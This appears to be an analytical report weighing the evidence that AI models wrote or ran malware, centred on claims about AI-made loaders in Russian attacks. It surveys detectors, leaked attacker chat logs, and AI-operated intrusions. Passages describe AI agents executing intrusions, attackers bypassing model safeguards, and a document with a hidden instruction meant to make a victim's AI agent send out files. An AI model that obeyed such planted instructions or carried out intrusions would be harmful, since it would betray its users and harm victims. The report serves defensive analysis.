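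Kaye sees signs of AI in some malicious scripts, where comments describe every function in the same format, sometimes with emojis. Kaye says that describing every function is good practice in software development, but malware authors don't normally do it. Compiling removes the comments, but log messages may survive, and Kaye looks for ones with uniform structure and good spelling. Obfuscation makes the judgement even harder, and it is difficult to tell whether the author or a model devised an unusual obfuscation technique.

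Kaye adds that not all code with these features is AI-generated. In the current job, Kaye has not knowingly analyzed any malware written entirely by AI. This is surprising for the leader of a threat intelligence team, given that other companies were reporting steep growth in AI-enabled attacks that year. It may be partly because Kaye's team concentrates on advertising fraud.

### Can software do better?

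Researchers have trained detectors on large collections of human- and AI-written code, and some results look excellent. *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026), an entry in a research competition, describes a language model trained further to detect AI-written code. It misclassified 601 of 100,000 validation samples (0.6%). The error rate was 0.5% for Python (more than 90% of the samples), 1.5% for C++ and 1.8% for Java. It also varied with the model that wrote the code, reaching 4.1% for one of IBM's Granite models.

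*AICD Bench* (2026) warns that narrow tests overstate how well detectors work, because a detector in real use will meet unfamiliar models and programming languages, and authors who try to mislead it. It provides a broader test of two million samples from 77 code generators in nine programming languages.

*MultiAIGCD* (2025) measured how well detectors recognize code from unfamiliar models. It trained detectors on code from every model in its collection except one, then tested them on human code and code from the missing model. Results were given as F1 scores, which combine how often a detector is right when it flags code as AI-written with how much of the AI-written code it finds. A perfect detector scores 1. Across three languages and several detectors, scores ranged from about 0.47 to 0.94. One detector scored 0.90 on Python code when GPT-4o was the missing model, but only 0.53 when Llama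 was.

Analysts rarely know which model to suspect of writing a loader, so these results are probably a better guide than the 0.6%. Neither study's figures cover PowerShell, the language of the Huntress script and two of Forbidden Hyena's scripts. Detectors for AI-written prose are no substitute. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) tested seven of them on code, and they performed poorly.

False alarms, in which a detector labels human code as AI-written, matter most to anyone who wants to count AI-generated malware. *From Tokens to Files* (2026) sensibly measures them by running its detector on human code from before AI assistance became widespread. The false-alarm rate in the worst programming language was about ten times the overall rate. The detector also raised far more false alarms when picking out individual lines or blocks than when judging whole files. The paper cautions that showing the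 flagged passages to a reviewer without further adjustment would present unreliable evidence as if it were proof.

Most detectors label code as either human-written or AI-generated, but a lot of code is partly both. *Droid* (2025) adds a category for code that a person wrote and a model then revised.

### One sign, two conclusions

Even an accurate sign can mislead if AI-generated malware is rare. Here is an invented example. Suppose that detailed comments appear in 80% of AI-written malware and 10% of human-written malware, and that an analyst examines 1,000 samples:

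| | If 5% of samples are AI-made | If half are AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made samples with the sign | 40 of 50 | 400 of 500 |
| Human-made samples with the sign | 95 of 950 | 50 of 500 |
| Chance that a sample with the sign is AI-made | 40 of 135, or 30% | 400 of 450, or 89% |

Comments distinguish AI-made programs from human-written ones equally well in both columns, but the first column has so many human-written programs that the few with comments outnumber the AI-made ones. BI.ZONE put AI-assisted attacks at no more than 1% of the total in 2025. If 1% of samples were AI-made, the chance that a commented program was AI-made would be about 7%.

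More signs help if they are independent. In the 5% case, finding a second independent sign that is as common as the first would raise the chance that a sample is AI-made from 30% to 77%. But BI.ZONE's four signs probably occur together, since someone who writes detailed comments is also likely to choose readable names. If two signs always appeared together, the chance would stay at 30%.

If only 1% of malware samples were AI-made, an analyst would need a combination of signs about 1,900 times as common in AI code as in human code to be 95% sure that AI wrote a given sample. Huntress's collection of oddities might conceivably come close to that ratio, but comments and readable names surely don't.

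Nobody knows what percentage of AI-made malware has traits such as detailed comments, and it is hard to measure because analysts seldom learn who wrote a sample. If they label malware as AI-made because it has detailed comments, they will find that most AI-made malware has detailed comments, whether or not that is true.

### VoidLink and the open directory

Analysts can also make the opposite error and miss that a model wrote the malware, as happened with VoidLink. VoidLink is a set of tools for taking over Linux computers, particularly in cloud systems, with more than 30 add-ons for use after a break-in. Check Point Research at first judged it to be the work of a coordinated team over several months because its architecture was so good.

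The analysts changed their minds only because the developer had mistakenly left a server directory open to anyone. It contained source code, plans, test reports and helper files from TRAE, a programming environment with a built-in AI assistant from the Chinese company ByteDance. TRAE creates the helper files automatically, and they preserved key parts of the developer's original instructions to the model. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) uses this material to reconstruct how a single person probably built the malware.

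The plans described more than 30 weeks of work by three fictional teams, each with its own programming language. The earliest plan was dated 27 November 2025, and a test report from 4 December recorded a working program of more than 88,000 lines. One person would have had to write over 12,000 lines a day, so it is very unlikely that the developer typed them.

Dates on a developer's files can be wrong, but by the time of the test report someone had already submitted a compiled copy of VoidLink to VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files. The analysts had also watched the program grow much faster than planned. The developer gave the model a small existing codebase to start from, but Check Point Research thinks the model rewrote all of it.

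The source code also followed the coding rules in the plans very closely. To test their account, the analysts gave the same documents to a model in TRAE, and it gradually produced code resembling VoidLink's. The test shows that a model could have written VoidLink from those plans, but it is weaker evidence than the dates. The analysts note that the documents left the model little room for interpretation, and a human team following such detailed plans might have produced something similar.

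Analysts didn't have the full conversation between VoidLink's developer and the model, so they can't show who wrote any particular line. The case that a model wrote most of VoidLink is still far stronger than any case based on style could be. SecurityBuzz credits the exposed plans and source code for this unusually strong case, though it notes that another company, Ontinue, took apart the compiled program.

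Check Point Research now advises analysts to assume by default that AI was involved, even when they see no sign of it. This may be prudent for defenders who need to be ready for fast-changing malware. It would be a bad rule for compiling statistics, because a company that adopted it would report a large rise in AI-assisted attacks even if attackers had changed nothing.

### What attackers typed

Coding assistants often keep logs of conversations on the user's computer. Red Canary, a security company, shows that these logs can contain the text of each message, the time and a session number, and that Anthropic's Claude Code also records the project folder. If an attacker leaves the logs exposed, researchers can read what the attacker asked for and often what the model did in response.

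In August 2026 Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, published an analysis of many such records from computers running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that attackers had exposed them by accident.

Analysts can use the logs to settle questions about authorship that they can't settle from code style. One operator ran a bulk-mail system and often gave the model orders as brief as "u do it". Over five sessions, the model chose how to build the system, made the changes and checked the results. It spent much of that time fixing faults that its earlier changes had caused. An analyst with only the finished system might have blamed those faults on a careless programmer.

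The same operator had the model draft emails to promote a mobile game. Cisco Talos could confirm that the model wrote them, but not that anyone sent them. Analysts can therefore establish from a log that AI wrote something without knowing whether it was used in an attack.

In another case, an attacker broke into file-sharing programs that had default or weak passwords and made the computers running them mine cryptocurrency. The operation had 582 connected machines at its peak, and payments reached the attacker's wallet. The attacker used AI throughout the same server environment to fix services and change code, but none of the recovered conversations directly connects AI to the mining tools. Cisco Talos was therefore right not to call those tools AI-generated.

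Researchers found a French-speaking operator's standing instructions to an AI assistant, along with tools, logs and stolen data, but no conversations with the assistant. The operator had a list of 9,180 potential targets, and the output came from 54 of them. Cisco Talos concludes from these files that the operator used AI to turn public research on a software flaw into a system for stealing passwords and keys. That inference is well supported, but the evidence is more like that for VoidLink than like a transcript.

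Even a long transcript may not reveal a user's motives. One Brazilian Portuguese speaker had 64 sessions in which the model ran more than 500 commands against websites. Some of the evidence suggests the user was a security consultant testing clients' systems, but some doesn't fit authorised work.

Across the logs, Cisco Talos found that results depended heavily on the attacker's skill. Novices got tools that technically worked but could hardly improve them, while experts built sophisticated systems. The sample is skewed, though, because it includes only people who left their logs exposed. Attackers who protect their servers better may use AI quite differently, and the logs don't show how much malware AI writes.

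Logs can also show whether a person or an AI carried out an intrusion. Check Point Research cites records from the servers of one person who broke into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. The operator typed 1,088 prompts, and the AI executed 5,317 commands, nearly five per prompt. These records are strong evidence that an AI operated the attack, but they would not by themselves prove that a model wrote any malware found on the agencies' computers.

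### What the AI companies can see

An AI provider can log an attacker's requests without relying on the attacker to make a mistake, because the requests pass through its own systems. Security Boulevard's *VoidLink Represents the Future of AI-Developed Malware* (2026) cites Anthropic's account of an espionage campaign in which a Chinese state group used Claude Code to automate 80% to 90% of the work. Analysts with access only to the victims' computers could hardly have produced that estimate, but outsiders have to take much of Anthropic's account on trust.

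Anthropic has also sorted 13,873 observations of malicious activity using the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. All of them fitted its categories, but it had no entries for what set the most dangerous users apart, such as letting an AI agent direct a whole attack. An analyst who records an intrusion only in the catalogue's terms could therefore leave out the AI's role.

An AI provider can't monitor models that attackers run on their own computers. Even when it sees its own model write a loader, it may not learn whether anyone used it. To link that loader to an attack, someone has to compare the code in the provider's records with a sample from a real attack.

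Some malware contains direct evidence that it uses AI. Google has described HONESTCUE, a malware family that experimentally prompts Google's Gemini model for code to download and run a second program. Analysts can find the prompt inside HONESTCUE, so they don't have to guess from style that AI is involved. But the prompt doesn't show whether AI wrote HONESTCUE itself, because a person could have written all of it and used Gemini only for the last step.

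### The evidence for BlackHawk

There appears to be no public evidence that AI wrote BlackHawk or the loaders that delivered it. Searches found no samples, list of signs of AI authorship, developer's files or logs. BI.ZONE may have strong private evidence, but if it judged these loaders as it judged Forbidden Hyena's scripts, it relied on style. IBM described Slopoly only as "likely" AI-generated.

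If the loaders were readable scripts, BI.ZONE's analysts could have checked the comments and variable names for signs of AI. Compiling or obfuscating the code would have removed much of that evidence, and the analysts would have needed other evidence to conclude confidently that AI wrote it.

BI.ZONE's claim would be much easier to assess if the company stated how many samples its analysts examined, which signs they found in each and how many of the attacks those samples came from. BI.ZONE could also apply the same criteria to loaders from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, when hardly any attacker could have used a chatbot to write one. Readers would have reason to distrust the criteria if they flagged 10% of those older loaders, but if they flagged none of several thousand, "made with generative AI" would be a fairly safe description of the new ones.

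To settle whether AI wrote the loader, analysts would need a record of its creation that matches a sample from a victim's computer. The record could be a project directory like VoidLink's, a prompt log or the AI provider's own data. BlackHawk and the loader that delivered it may have different authors, so each would need its own match. A match would also cover only one version of one loader, so BI.ZONE would have to show that the other attacks used the same code before attributing the whole 250% rise to attacks with AI-made loaders.

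## What have other researchers found in real attacks?

Security companies and a Ukrainian government agency have found code in real attacks that they think an AI model wrote, so BI.ZONE's claim about AI-made loaders is plausible. But most of them attribute a different part of the attack to AI, such as a backdoor or a data stealer. Researchers say AI helped with a loader in only two of the cases, DeepLoad and GREYVIBE. None of the organizations mentions BlackHawk.

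### DeepLoad

The closest parallel is DeepLoad, malware that the security company ReliaQuest found in corporate networks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *DeepLoad Malware Combines ClickFix With AI-Generated Code to Avoid Detection*, ReliaQuest warned about it on 30 March 2026, and it seems to have first appeared on dark web markets in February, when its main purpose was to steal from cryptocurrency wallets. The surge BI.ZONE reported also began in February, but that may be a coincidence, as ReliaQuest doesn't mention Russia.

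The DeepLoad attacks started with ClickFix, a trick in which a fake error message persuades people to run the attacker's command on their own computers. The command fetched a loader whose few working lines sat beneath thousands of lines of meaningless filler, which made it hard for scanners to recognise. In *DeepLoad Malware Pairs ClickFix Delivery with AI-Generated Evasion*, McCabe and Currie say with "high confidence" that AI produced this filler, but call it only a "realistic possibility" that AI also helped write the attack logic.

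McCabe and Currie's evidence is the amount and consistency of the filler, and they think so much of it probably rules out a human author. Nobody would type it by hand, but a programmer can write a short program to generate it, and malware authors were scrambling their code automatically long before chatbots existed. McCabe and Currie concede that a template-based tool could have produced the filler, but think its quality points to AI. They don't compare it with the output of ordinary obfuscation tools, so readers can't check that judgement. The evidence fits "likely", which they use elsewhere in the report, better than "high confidence".

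If they are right, AI wrote most of the loader's lines but perhaps none of its working code. Analysts could reasonably call that either AI-generated malware or a human-written loader wrapped in AI-generated code. BI.ZONE's phrase "made with generative AI" would cover both.

Press coverage made AI's role sound larger than the researchers did. CyberScoop's headline, *Researchers say credential-stealing campaign used AI to build evasion 'at every stage'*, combines two separate statements. McCabe and Currie wrote that DeepLoad evades detection at every stage, but they were confident of AI use only in the obfuscation.

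In the attacks ReliaQuest described, a separate program began stealing saved passwords before the main malware had finished installing, so blocking the loader didn't stop the theft. A malicious browser extension also captured passwords as people typed them. The malware copied itself to USB drives as files disguised as installers for familiar programs, and one computer that seemed clean became infected again three days later. ReliaQuest doesn't give the number of victims or their countries.

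### Slopoly

IBM X-Force found Slopoly, a backdoor, on a victim's server during a ransomware attack in early 2026. Slopoly contacts a command-and-control server and runs the commands it receives. It gave the attackers access to the victim's server for more than a week. IBM does not name the victim, but it identifies the attackers as Hive0163, a group that extorts money from companies and has carried out several major attacks with the Interlock ransomware.

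IBM's case for AI authorship rests mostly on style, such as extensive comments and accurately named variables, but two oddities strengthen it. The script contains an unused function, which may be left over from an earlier draft. A comment also wrongly describes the script as "polymorphic", meaning able to rewrite its own code. People exaggerate in comments too, but it is odd for someone skilled enough to write a working backdoor to make this mistake.

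The variable names show that the author wanted a malicious program, so the attackers got around any safeguards the model had. IBM could not identify the model, but infers that it was a less advanced one because it considers the script "mediocre at best". That inference is shaky, because a careless user can get mediocre code out of a good model.

It's unclear how much Slopoly contributed to the harm because IBM couldn't recover any of the commands the attackers sent through it. The attackers already had other backdoors in the network and installed Slopoly late in the attack, so IBM thinks they were trying it out. The ransomware came packaged in a loader called JunkFiction, one of the group's private tools, which IBM doesn't attribute to AI. The attack would probably have gone much the same way without Slopoly.

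Slopoly is therefore good evidence that an established ransomware group used AI-generated malware around the time of the BlackHawk surge, but not that anyone was using AI to make loaders.

IBM also thinks the attackers produced the script with a builder, a program that generates copies with different settings. Builders are standard tools for making malware and don't need AI. If Hive0163 had sent out hundreds of different Slopoly copies, an analyst might have attributed the variety to an AI model, even if the model had written the code only once.

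OECD's *AI-Generated Slopoly Malware Used in Hive0163 Ransomware Attacks*, an entry in the AI Incidents Monitor with a machine-written summary, omits IBM's "likely" and adds that Slopoly enabled data theft. The BlackHawk claim could also have lost a "likely" when it was retold.

### The Ukrainian finding

Ukraine's State Service of Special Communications and Information Protection (SSSCIP) reported AI-made malware well before BI.ZONE did. Its *Russian Cyber Operations*, which covers the first half of 2025, says that hackers were using AI for more than phishing messages and that some malware samples showed "clear signs" of AI generation.

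WRECKSTEEL is the only program that SSSCIP specifically links to AI. The activity cluster UAC-0219 used it to spy on Ukraine's Defence Forces. WRECKSTEEL searched for certain types of files, took screenshots and sent everything to the attackers' server. The attackers then left without trying to keep access to the computer. SSSCIP calls this tactic "Steal & Go" and attributes it to how quickly defenders now block the attackers' servers.

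The attackers first wrote WRECKSTEEL in one scripting language and later in another, PowerShell, and SSSCIP suspects AI only in the PowerShell versions. The attackers may have had a model translate their existing program, although the agency doesn't suggest this. SSSCIP also doesn't say that AI wrote the loader, a separate script that downloaded and started WRECKSTEEL.

Where SSSCIP discusses the program itself, it also weakens the introduction's "clear signs" to "reason to believe", and it doesn't list the signs. *War in Ukraine's cyberspace*, published by Estonia's state cyber authority, RIA, also mentions traces of AI-generated code in WRECKSTEEL and adds that the attackers used the program against government bodies and critical infrastructure. RIA cites unnamed experts, who may well be relying on the Ukrainian analysis, so it would be a mistake to count this as an independent finding.

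Ukraine's SSSCIP handled 3,018 incidents in the first half of 2025, 17% more than in the previous six months. Malware infections rose from 13% to 21% of incidents (from about 330 to about 630). SSSCIP attributes this rise to new ways of distributing malware and doesn't say what share involved AI. The Record's *Russian hackers turn to AI as old tactics fail, Ukrainian CERT says* describes hackers as "increasingly" experimenting with AI-generated malware. That may be true, but SSSCIP published no counts that would show an increase.

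In the second half of the year, the total fell by 4%, to 2,909. SSSCIP's *Cyber Threats* calls this the first such decline since the full-scale invasion and says that infections fell too, though attackers distributed slightly more malware. The report doesn't mention AI. The attackers probably didn't stop using it, and the agency may have had nothing new to add. Still, AI-made malware did not lead to a lasting surge in incidents in Ukraine, so there is no reason to assume it must have caused one in Russia.

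### GREYVIBE

The best evidence for AI-assisted loaders also comes from Ukraine. On 28 May 2026, the Finnish security company WithSecure (2026) announced that it had found a previously unknown group, GREYVIBE, which had been attacking Ukrainian soldiers, government bodies and businesses since at least August 2025. WithSecure thinks the group's members speak Russian and that their activities serve the Russian state's interests.

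Hassan Nejad's *GREYVIBE* describes at least six phishing campaigns, in which the senders posed as Ukrainian officials, among others. It also describes a set of fake websites for Ukrainian adult clubs. The attackers used invented female profiles on Telegram to win targets' trust, then sent them to these sites. The confirmed victims included Ukrainian combatants, and many victims were in Kharkiv. A later version of the sites had a live call feature that could record the victim's voice and picture.

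According to Hassan Nejad, the group used AI to make pictures and websites for its lures, write malware, and produce commands and scripts to use after a break-in. This malware includes several of the group's loaders and obfuscators, as well as LegionRelay, a remote access trojan the operators used to steal files, browser data, and Telegram and WhatsApp messages.

The group had four custom programs of this last kind and replaced them over time, with the newest appearing in March 2026. During the weeks of the BlackHawk surge, the group was routinely attacking people with loading and obfuscation scripts that AI had probably helped to write. This resembles BI.ZONE's account more closely than any other published case, except that the targets were Ukrainian.

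Hassan Nejad is less sure about these scripts than about the group's use of AI in general. WithSecure claims "strong evidence" of systematic AI use, based partly on traces that AI tools left in the group's pictures. Hassan Nejad has only "moderate confidence" that the group developed several of the four loaders and obfuscators with AI. The different confidence levels are right, because an AI-generated photograph doesn't show whether AI was used to write the loader.

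Design flaws in LegionRelay exposed some of the functions on the attackers' server, so WithSecure could also watch the group at work over a long period. This makes its account of the victims and the stolen data more reliable than one based only on malware samples.

### Nine groups, or perhaps eight

F6, a Russian security company that competes with BI.ZONE, told CNews in October 2026 that at least nine state-aligned groups had used AI tools in targeted attacks on Russian companies that year. F6 calls the attacks "hybrid" because people run them and use AI as a tool.

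Antipov lists eight named groups and one activity that F6 has not been able to link to any group. If that activity belongs to one of the eight, the total is eight rather than nine. The targets included industrial and trading companies, government bodies and the military sector.

F6 says such cases were isolated in Russia in 2025, when it noted AI use by two groups, Rezet and PseudoSticky. The rise from two groups to nine is 350%, but some of the nine may have used AI earlier without F6 noticing.

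F6's findings are consistent with BI.ZONE's statement that less than 1% of attacks on Russian companies in 2025 were AI-assisted. Both companies describe AI use in attacks as rare in 2025 and more common in 2026. Their findings may not be fully independent, because one group on F6's list, Eagle Werewolf, has a name in BI.ZONE's style, which suggests that F6 drew on BI.ZONE's research for at least that group.

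The evidence Antipov describes is different for each group:

- In February, F6 found a malicious script from Mythic Likho, a group that has attacked Russian organisations since 2024. The format and structure of the comments suggested that AI had helped to write it.
- F6 found CyberStrikeAI, an openly available platform that uses AI to direct more than 100 security tools, on a server linked to PhantomCore. The service was not running during the PhantomCore campaign that F6 had studied, so F6 could not connect the two.
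- In October, an unknown group sent out a document with a hidden instruction for AI agents. If the victim's own AI agent read the document and had enough access, it might collect files and send them to the attackers.

The Mythic Likho script is the closest of these cases to BlackHawk in time and place, since F6 found it in Russia in the first month of the reported surge. But it is a single script, F6 judged from its comments that AI was used, and Antipov doesn't say it was a loader.

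The PhantomCore finding shows that a group had an AI tool, but not how the group used it. In the October case, the attackers targeted the victim's AI agent and may not have used AI themselves, because a person can write an instruction to an agent in a few minutes. This case is probably the ninth activity on F6's list. If so, F6's count mixes groups that use AI with at least one that attacks other people's AI.

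The trend is similar outside Russia. TrendAI's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026), from the research arm of the security company Trend Micro, found AI in more stages of state-aligned attacks in the first half of 2026, and says that groups aligned with China used it to build malware. Like F6, TrendAI describes how widely attackers use AI, not how many attacks they carried out with any one loader.

### One panel and 7,000 emails

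In November, F6 published a closer look at Rezet, an espionage group also known as Rare Werewolf. The group accounted for the whole increase in Positive Technologies' second-quarter sample count. Antipov reports that F6 had found the group's control panel, AnyDoor, which an operator can use to prepare malicious files, choose decoy documents, upload a list of addresses and send the emails. The panel also lists the infected computers.

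F6 thinks the developers used AI to make the panel, based on the comments in the code, the look of the interface and errors in the logic of the scripts. This evidence is again stylistic, but F6 had a lot of material to judge. The attackers had not put a password on the panel, so F6's analysts could look through its functions and mailing records. F6 found the panel again after the attackers moved it to another server in October.

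The records showed more than 7,000 sent emails and one failed mailing to over 4,800 addresses, some of them at domains that don't exist. From September, the group attacked industrial, oil and gas, medical, research and other organisations in Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan. When an attack succeeded, the operators could connect to the computer without the user's approval. F6 counted emails rather than victims, so it's unclear how often attacks succeeded. The campaign names misspell the Russian word for "drones" in more than one way, which suggests that people still did at least some of the work.

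AnyDoor shows how a surge like BlackHawk's could come about. A model may have helped write the panel once, and one group then used the panel to send thousands of emails. Even an exact count of those emails wouldn't measure how much malware AI had written, because F6 attributes the panel to AI but not the malicious files the group sent with it.

The panel probably doesn't explain Rare Werewolf's extra samples in the second quarter, since F6 dates this wave of attacks from September.

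### When a model works inside the victim's network

Between 31 October and 12 November 2026, detailed accounts of AI-operated attacks appeared from Wiz, Kaspersky, Bitdefender and Symantec.

Symantec's case shows the sharpest contrast between a person and a model. *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer* (2026) describes attackers who got into an American retailer's web server in September and at first typed short, error-filled commands by hand. Security software blocked everything they tried to install, and they ran the same blocked loader five times in about 20 minutes.

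The next day, the attackers submitted long scripts without typing errors. Some began with comments that stated a hypothesis, referred to earlier results and corrected a previous conclusion, which people rarely write in a command they will use once. Within about ten minutes of first examining the retailer's network monitoring software, the attackers had used one of its components to run commands on a second server. They then stole credentials for the company's network. Symantec saw no data theft or encryption, but thinks the attackers wanted money and may have been preparing for ransomware.

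Symantec has high confidence that AI helped and moderate confidence that a person was passing text back and forth between the model and the server. It could not identify the model.

However, the attackers probably didn't just turn to AI overnight after struggling by hand. Similar scripts had appeared on three of the retailer's database servers on 18 September, several days before the clumsy typing, so the attackers evidently had an AI tool by then. Either they chose not to use it on the web server, or the person typing there didn't have it.

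The loader was the part of this attack that didn't work, and it overlapped with loader files from two earlier intrusions that showed no signs of AI. BI.ZONE described attacks with AI-made loaders that people may otherwise have run in the usual way. The retailer's attackers apparently had a conventional loader and used AI for the intrusion itself.

Bitdefender's case also dates from September. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu describes how a criminal working with the 3AM ransomware broke into a group of UK schools and connected their separate networks to reach more of them. Baciu calls this a hybrid operation because some commands look like a person's work and others look like the work of an agentic loop, a program that feeds each result to a model and runs whatever the model returns.

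The attacker's behaviour suggests that a person chose the tasks and a model handled the retries. When a command failed, the next attempt came after about the same delay whether the attacker had changed one detail or rewritten the whole thing, though a person would normally need longer for a rewrite. Moving on to a new task took minutes. The attacker also made mistakes in addressing the school's backup software that suggest a person or model was working from memory instead of the manual.

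Baciu could not examine the attacker's machine and can't say which model the attacker used, or even rule out that a person was copying text to and from a chatbot.

Wiz, a cloud security company, analysed three intrusions in which AI agents seem to have done most of the technical work. In one, the attackers took over a server that ran a platform for building AI applications and used it to attack dozens of similar servers. In another, the attackers got in through a company's internet gateway and tried 12 lines of attack, changing tactics whenever a request failed. In the third, the attackers stole cloud credentials and spread through several parts of the system, and one script had a comment comparing its results with those of "another agent". Wiz says that the agents' autonomy varied and that some of its evidence is indirect.

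All three companies relied partly on timing, but they drew different conclusions from it:

| Case | Pace | Who was running the commands? |
|---|---|---|
| US retailer (Symantec) | About 50 scripts in two hours, never less than 7 seconds apart | Probably a person relaying a model's output |
| UK schools (Baciu) | Nine retries, each after 40 to 101 seconds | Probably a person for the tasks and an AI agent for the retries |
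| AI application server (Wiz, in Antipov) | 99 scripts in a day, a new one every minute or two | Mostly an AI agent |
| Company gateway (Wiz, in Antipov) | 602 steps in four and a half hours, or one every 27 seconds on average | Mostly an AI agent |

Symantec inferred that a person was relaying the AI's scripts, even though some arrived within seconds of each other, while Baciu suspected that an automatic loop was behind much slower retries. Either may be right, since both also considered what the attackers did between commands. But a person copying from a chatbot could easily retry every 40 seconds, so the pace alone doesn't show whether an AI agent was running the attack. Wiz's evidence of automation is stronger because one of the intrusions it reported lasted 21 hours, a long time for a person to keep copying and pasting.

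Kaspersky found attackers using CyberStrikeAI, the platform that F6 had seen on PhantomCore's server, against educational organisations in Latin America and Africa. According to CNews, the attackers used it to automate several stages of the attack, starting with reconnaissance. This makes it more plausible that PhantomCore installed the platform for real use, but doesn't prove that it did. CNews' headline presents Kaspersky's work as the first detailed technical analysis of a real AI-automated attack, which is doubtful because the Russian press had reported Wiz's analysis two days earlier.

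### Why these cases can't confirm the BlackHawk figure

An attacker who has a model write a loader needs the model only before the attack. In an AI-operated attack, the model has to keep working on each victim's network, but the attack may not need new malware. Apart from the ransomware, the attacker who hit the UK schools relied on a few public tools and programs that come with Windows. A company that searched only for AI-written loaders would have missed this case.

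The companies' totals are just as hard to compare, because Symantec and Bitdefender may well be counting different things. Symantec says it has investigated dozens of AI-assisted attacks since May, mostly in September, while Baciu calls the 3AM case the first of its kind that Bitdefender has investigated. Baciu reserves "AI-assisted" for attacks in which human engineers build the tools with AI's help. By that definition, Symantec's retailer case would be AI-operated.

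A company that counts samples could mistake two break-ins for a surge in AI-generated malware. In two of the intrusions Wiz reported, the attackers produced a total of at least 250 scripts, equal to almost a third of the 808 samples Positive Technologies counted for the first quarter of 2026.

Symantec's and Bitdefender's cases also came about six months after the BlackHawk surge, when attackers had newer models and more practice. The cases make it more plausible that criminals were using AI in February, but another company would have to identify BlackHawk in its own records and count the attacks in the same weeks to confirm the 250% figure.

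## What difference does an AI-made loader make to attackers and defenders?

An AI-made loader probably saves an attacker some time and money, but it seldom allows an attack that would otherwise be impossible. Security companies and journalists often credit AI with larger effects, saying that it lets less skilled people attack, makes new versions of malware cheap to produce, and writes new code that escapes signature detection, which recognises malware by features of known samples. Some evidence supports each claim, but criminals could already buy much of the same help.

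AI models are well suited to writing loaders. A loader is short and does much the same as an ordinary installer or updater, and models have learned from plenty of code like that. The attacker can also replace a faulty loader without changing the payload. A loader doesn't need to be well made, because it only has to work until the payload starts, and antivirus companies soon recognise it once they have a sample. IBM thought Slopoly mediocre, but the malware gave its operators access to a server for more than a week.

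### Can less skilled people now attack?

BI.ZONE's own research is mostly evidence against this claim. *Dark AI*, which it published in June 2026, studied more than 7,400 posts on underground sites. About 77% of them discussed how to get round the safety restrictions of public models. The code people obtained this way usually contained errors and failed to run, though skilled programmers could combine fragments of it into something that worked.

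Another 22% of the posts, or about 1,600, were about "uncensored" models, which lack such restrictions. Some of these models are free and others cost between $6 and $990 a month, which BI.ZONE says is comparable to the price of public models. About 30% of them are public models with ready-made instructions added. The rest are open-source models trained further to produce malicious material.

BI.ZONE tested the most popular uncensored models, and none produced a finished tool. The best scripts had a sound structure, but their most important parts were broken or only half worked, and the worst scripts didn't run. BI.ZONE's Oleg Skulkin concluded that the models can speed up routine work for experienced attackers but can't make up for a novice's lack of knowledge.

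BI.ZONE found AI-made loaders in the BlackHawk attacks, then reported in June that no model it tested had produced a finished tool. It doesn't say how many models it tested or what it asked them to write. The tests may have asked for something harder than a loader, since a model that can't write working ransomware may still manage a short program that downloads a file and starts it. Alternatively, a competent programmer may have repaired what a model had written. In that case the BlackHawk loaders are evidence that AI helps skilled attackers, but little evidence that it helps novices.

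Positive Technologies' *ИИ в 2026* also finds that experienced attackers gain the most, especially the professional groups behind long, targeted intrusions, and predicts that this will continue for the next few years. It also explains why many criminal chatbots disappoint their buyers. A leak in February 2026 showed that WormGPT, which attracted a lot of press coverage in 2023, was a small open model, Mistral-7B, with a collection of summarised news about cyberattacks. Most of the hacking tools its sellers advertised didn't exist. Only 200 of the more than 4,000 leaked accounts had subscribed to a plan.

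The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) has a similar example. The sellers of the Xanthorox toolkit advertised it as a custom, privately hosted AI for attacks, but it ran on several commercial products, including Google's Gemini.

BI.ZONE's tests of uncensored models understate what attackers can get if the strongest models that criminals use are ordinary commercial ones, as Positive Technologies believes. The developer of VoidLink and the person who broke into nine Mexican government agencies both got working results from mainstream coding tools, though neither seems to have been a beginner.

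The best evidence for the claim comes from research that Google released in September, which Townsend (2026) reported in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes one case, in which a criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems and ran AI agents there. In under six hours, the attacker planned, built and ran a campaign that stole thousands of other organisations' credentials. The agents managed the scanning and fixed problems as they arose. According to Google, attacks of this size and speed usually come from larger groups with more resources.

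However, an attacker with few resources can still be skilled. This one could already break into a cloud system and had prepared written instructions for the agents to follow. Here, AI mainly replaced a team of helpers.

Positive Technologies describes a case closer to what people fear. An attacker whom Amazon's researchers judged to be of average skill used AI to compromise more than 600 FortiGate devices, which companies use to protect their networks. The attacker didn't need to exploit software flaws, because the devices had exposed ports and weak passwords. AI seems to help an attacker of average skill find many poorly protected victims, but this falls far short of letting anyone attack any target.

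A beginner can also buy a product with AI built in. Check Point Research describes EvilTokens, a phishing service that reads a victim's stolen emails and drafts fraudulent ones in the victim's style. The buyer needs no knowledge of AI because somebody skilled has already built the product. PowerLoader let less skilled people attack in the same way, since its buyers didn't have to know how to write a loader.

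The underground job market also suggests that skill still matters. Sophos' *AI in the underground* reports more offers since the start of 2026 to hire or work with specialists who can use AI for other criminals. Criminals would have little reason to recruit these specialists if the models did everything a novice needed.

### Was BI.ZONE right about full automation?

BI.ZONE also concluded in June that cyberattacks could not be fully automated. Only about 1% of the posts (some 74) dealt with using AI throughout an attack. The forums offered systems meant to automate whole attacks, mostly built on open-source tools for security testing. BI.ZONE found that these could produce a step-by-step plan, but some of the steps couldn't be carried out. An operator who couldn't interpret the results and move the attack from one phase to the next by hand was likely to get stuck.

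Part of this conclusion now looks wrong. AI agents apparently did most of the technical work in the intrusions that Wiz reported. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes an operation that went further. Google's researchers found an exposed server with a system called exploit_agent, which used several AI models. It compared the code of popular web applications before and after a security patch, worked out what the patch had fixed, wrote an attack on the flaw and launched it. Google says this was the first time it had seen attackers automate finding and exploiting flaws without human involvement.

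When BI.ZONE stated that even the most advanced models couldn't carry out an attack autonomously, the Mexican case already gave reason to doubt it, and by November the statement was out of date for large parts of an attack. Positive Technologies had similarly judged that people still had to direct the models and carry out the stages that nobody could automate.

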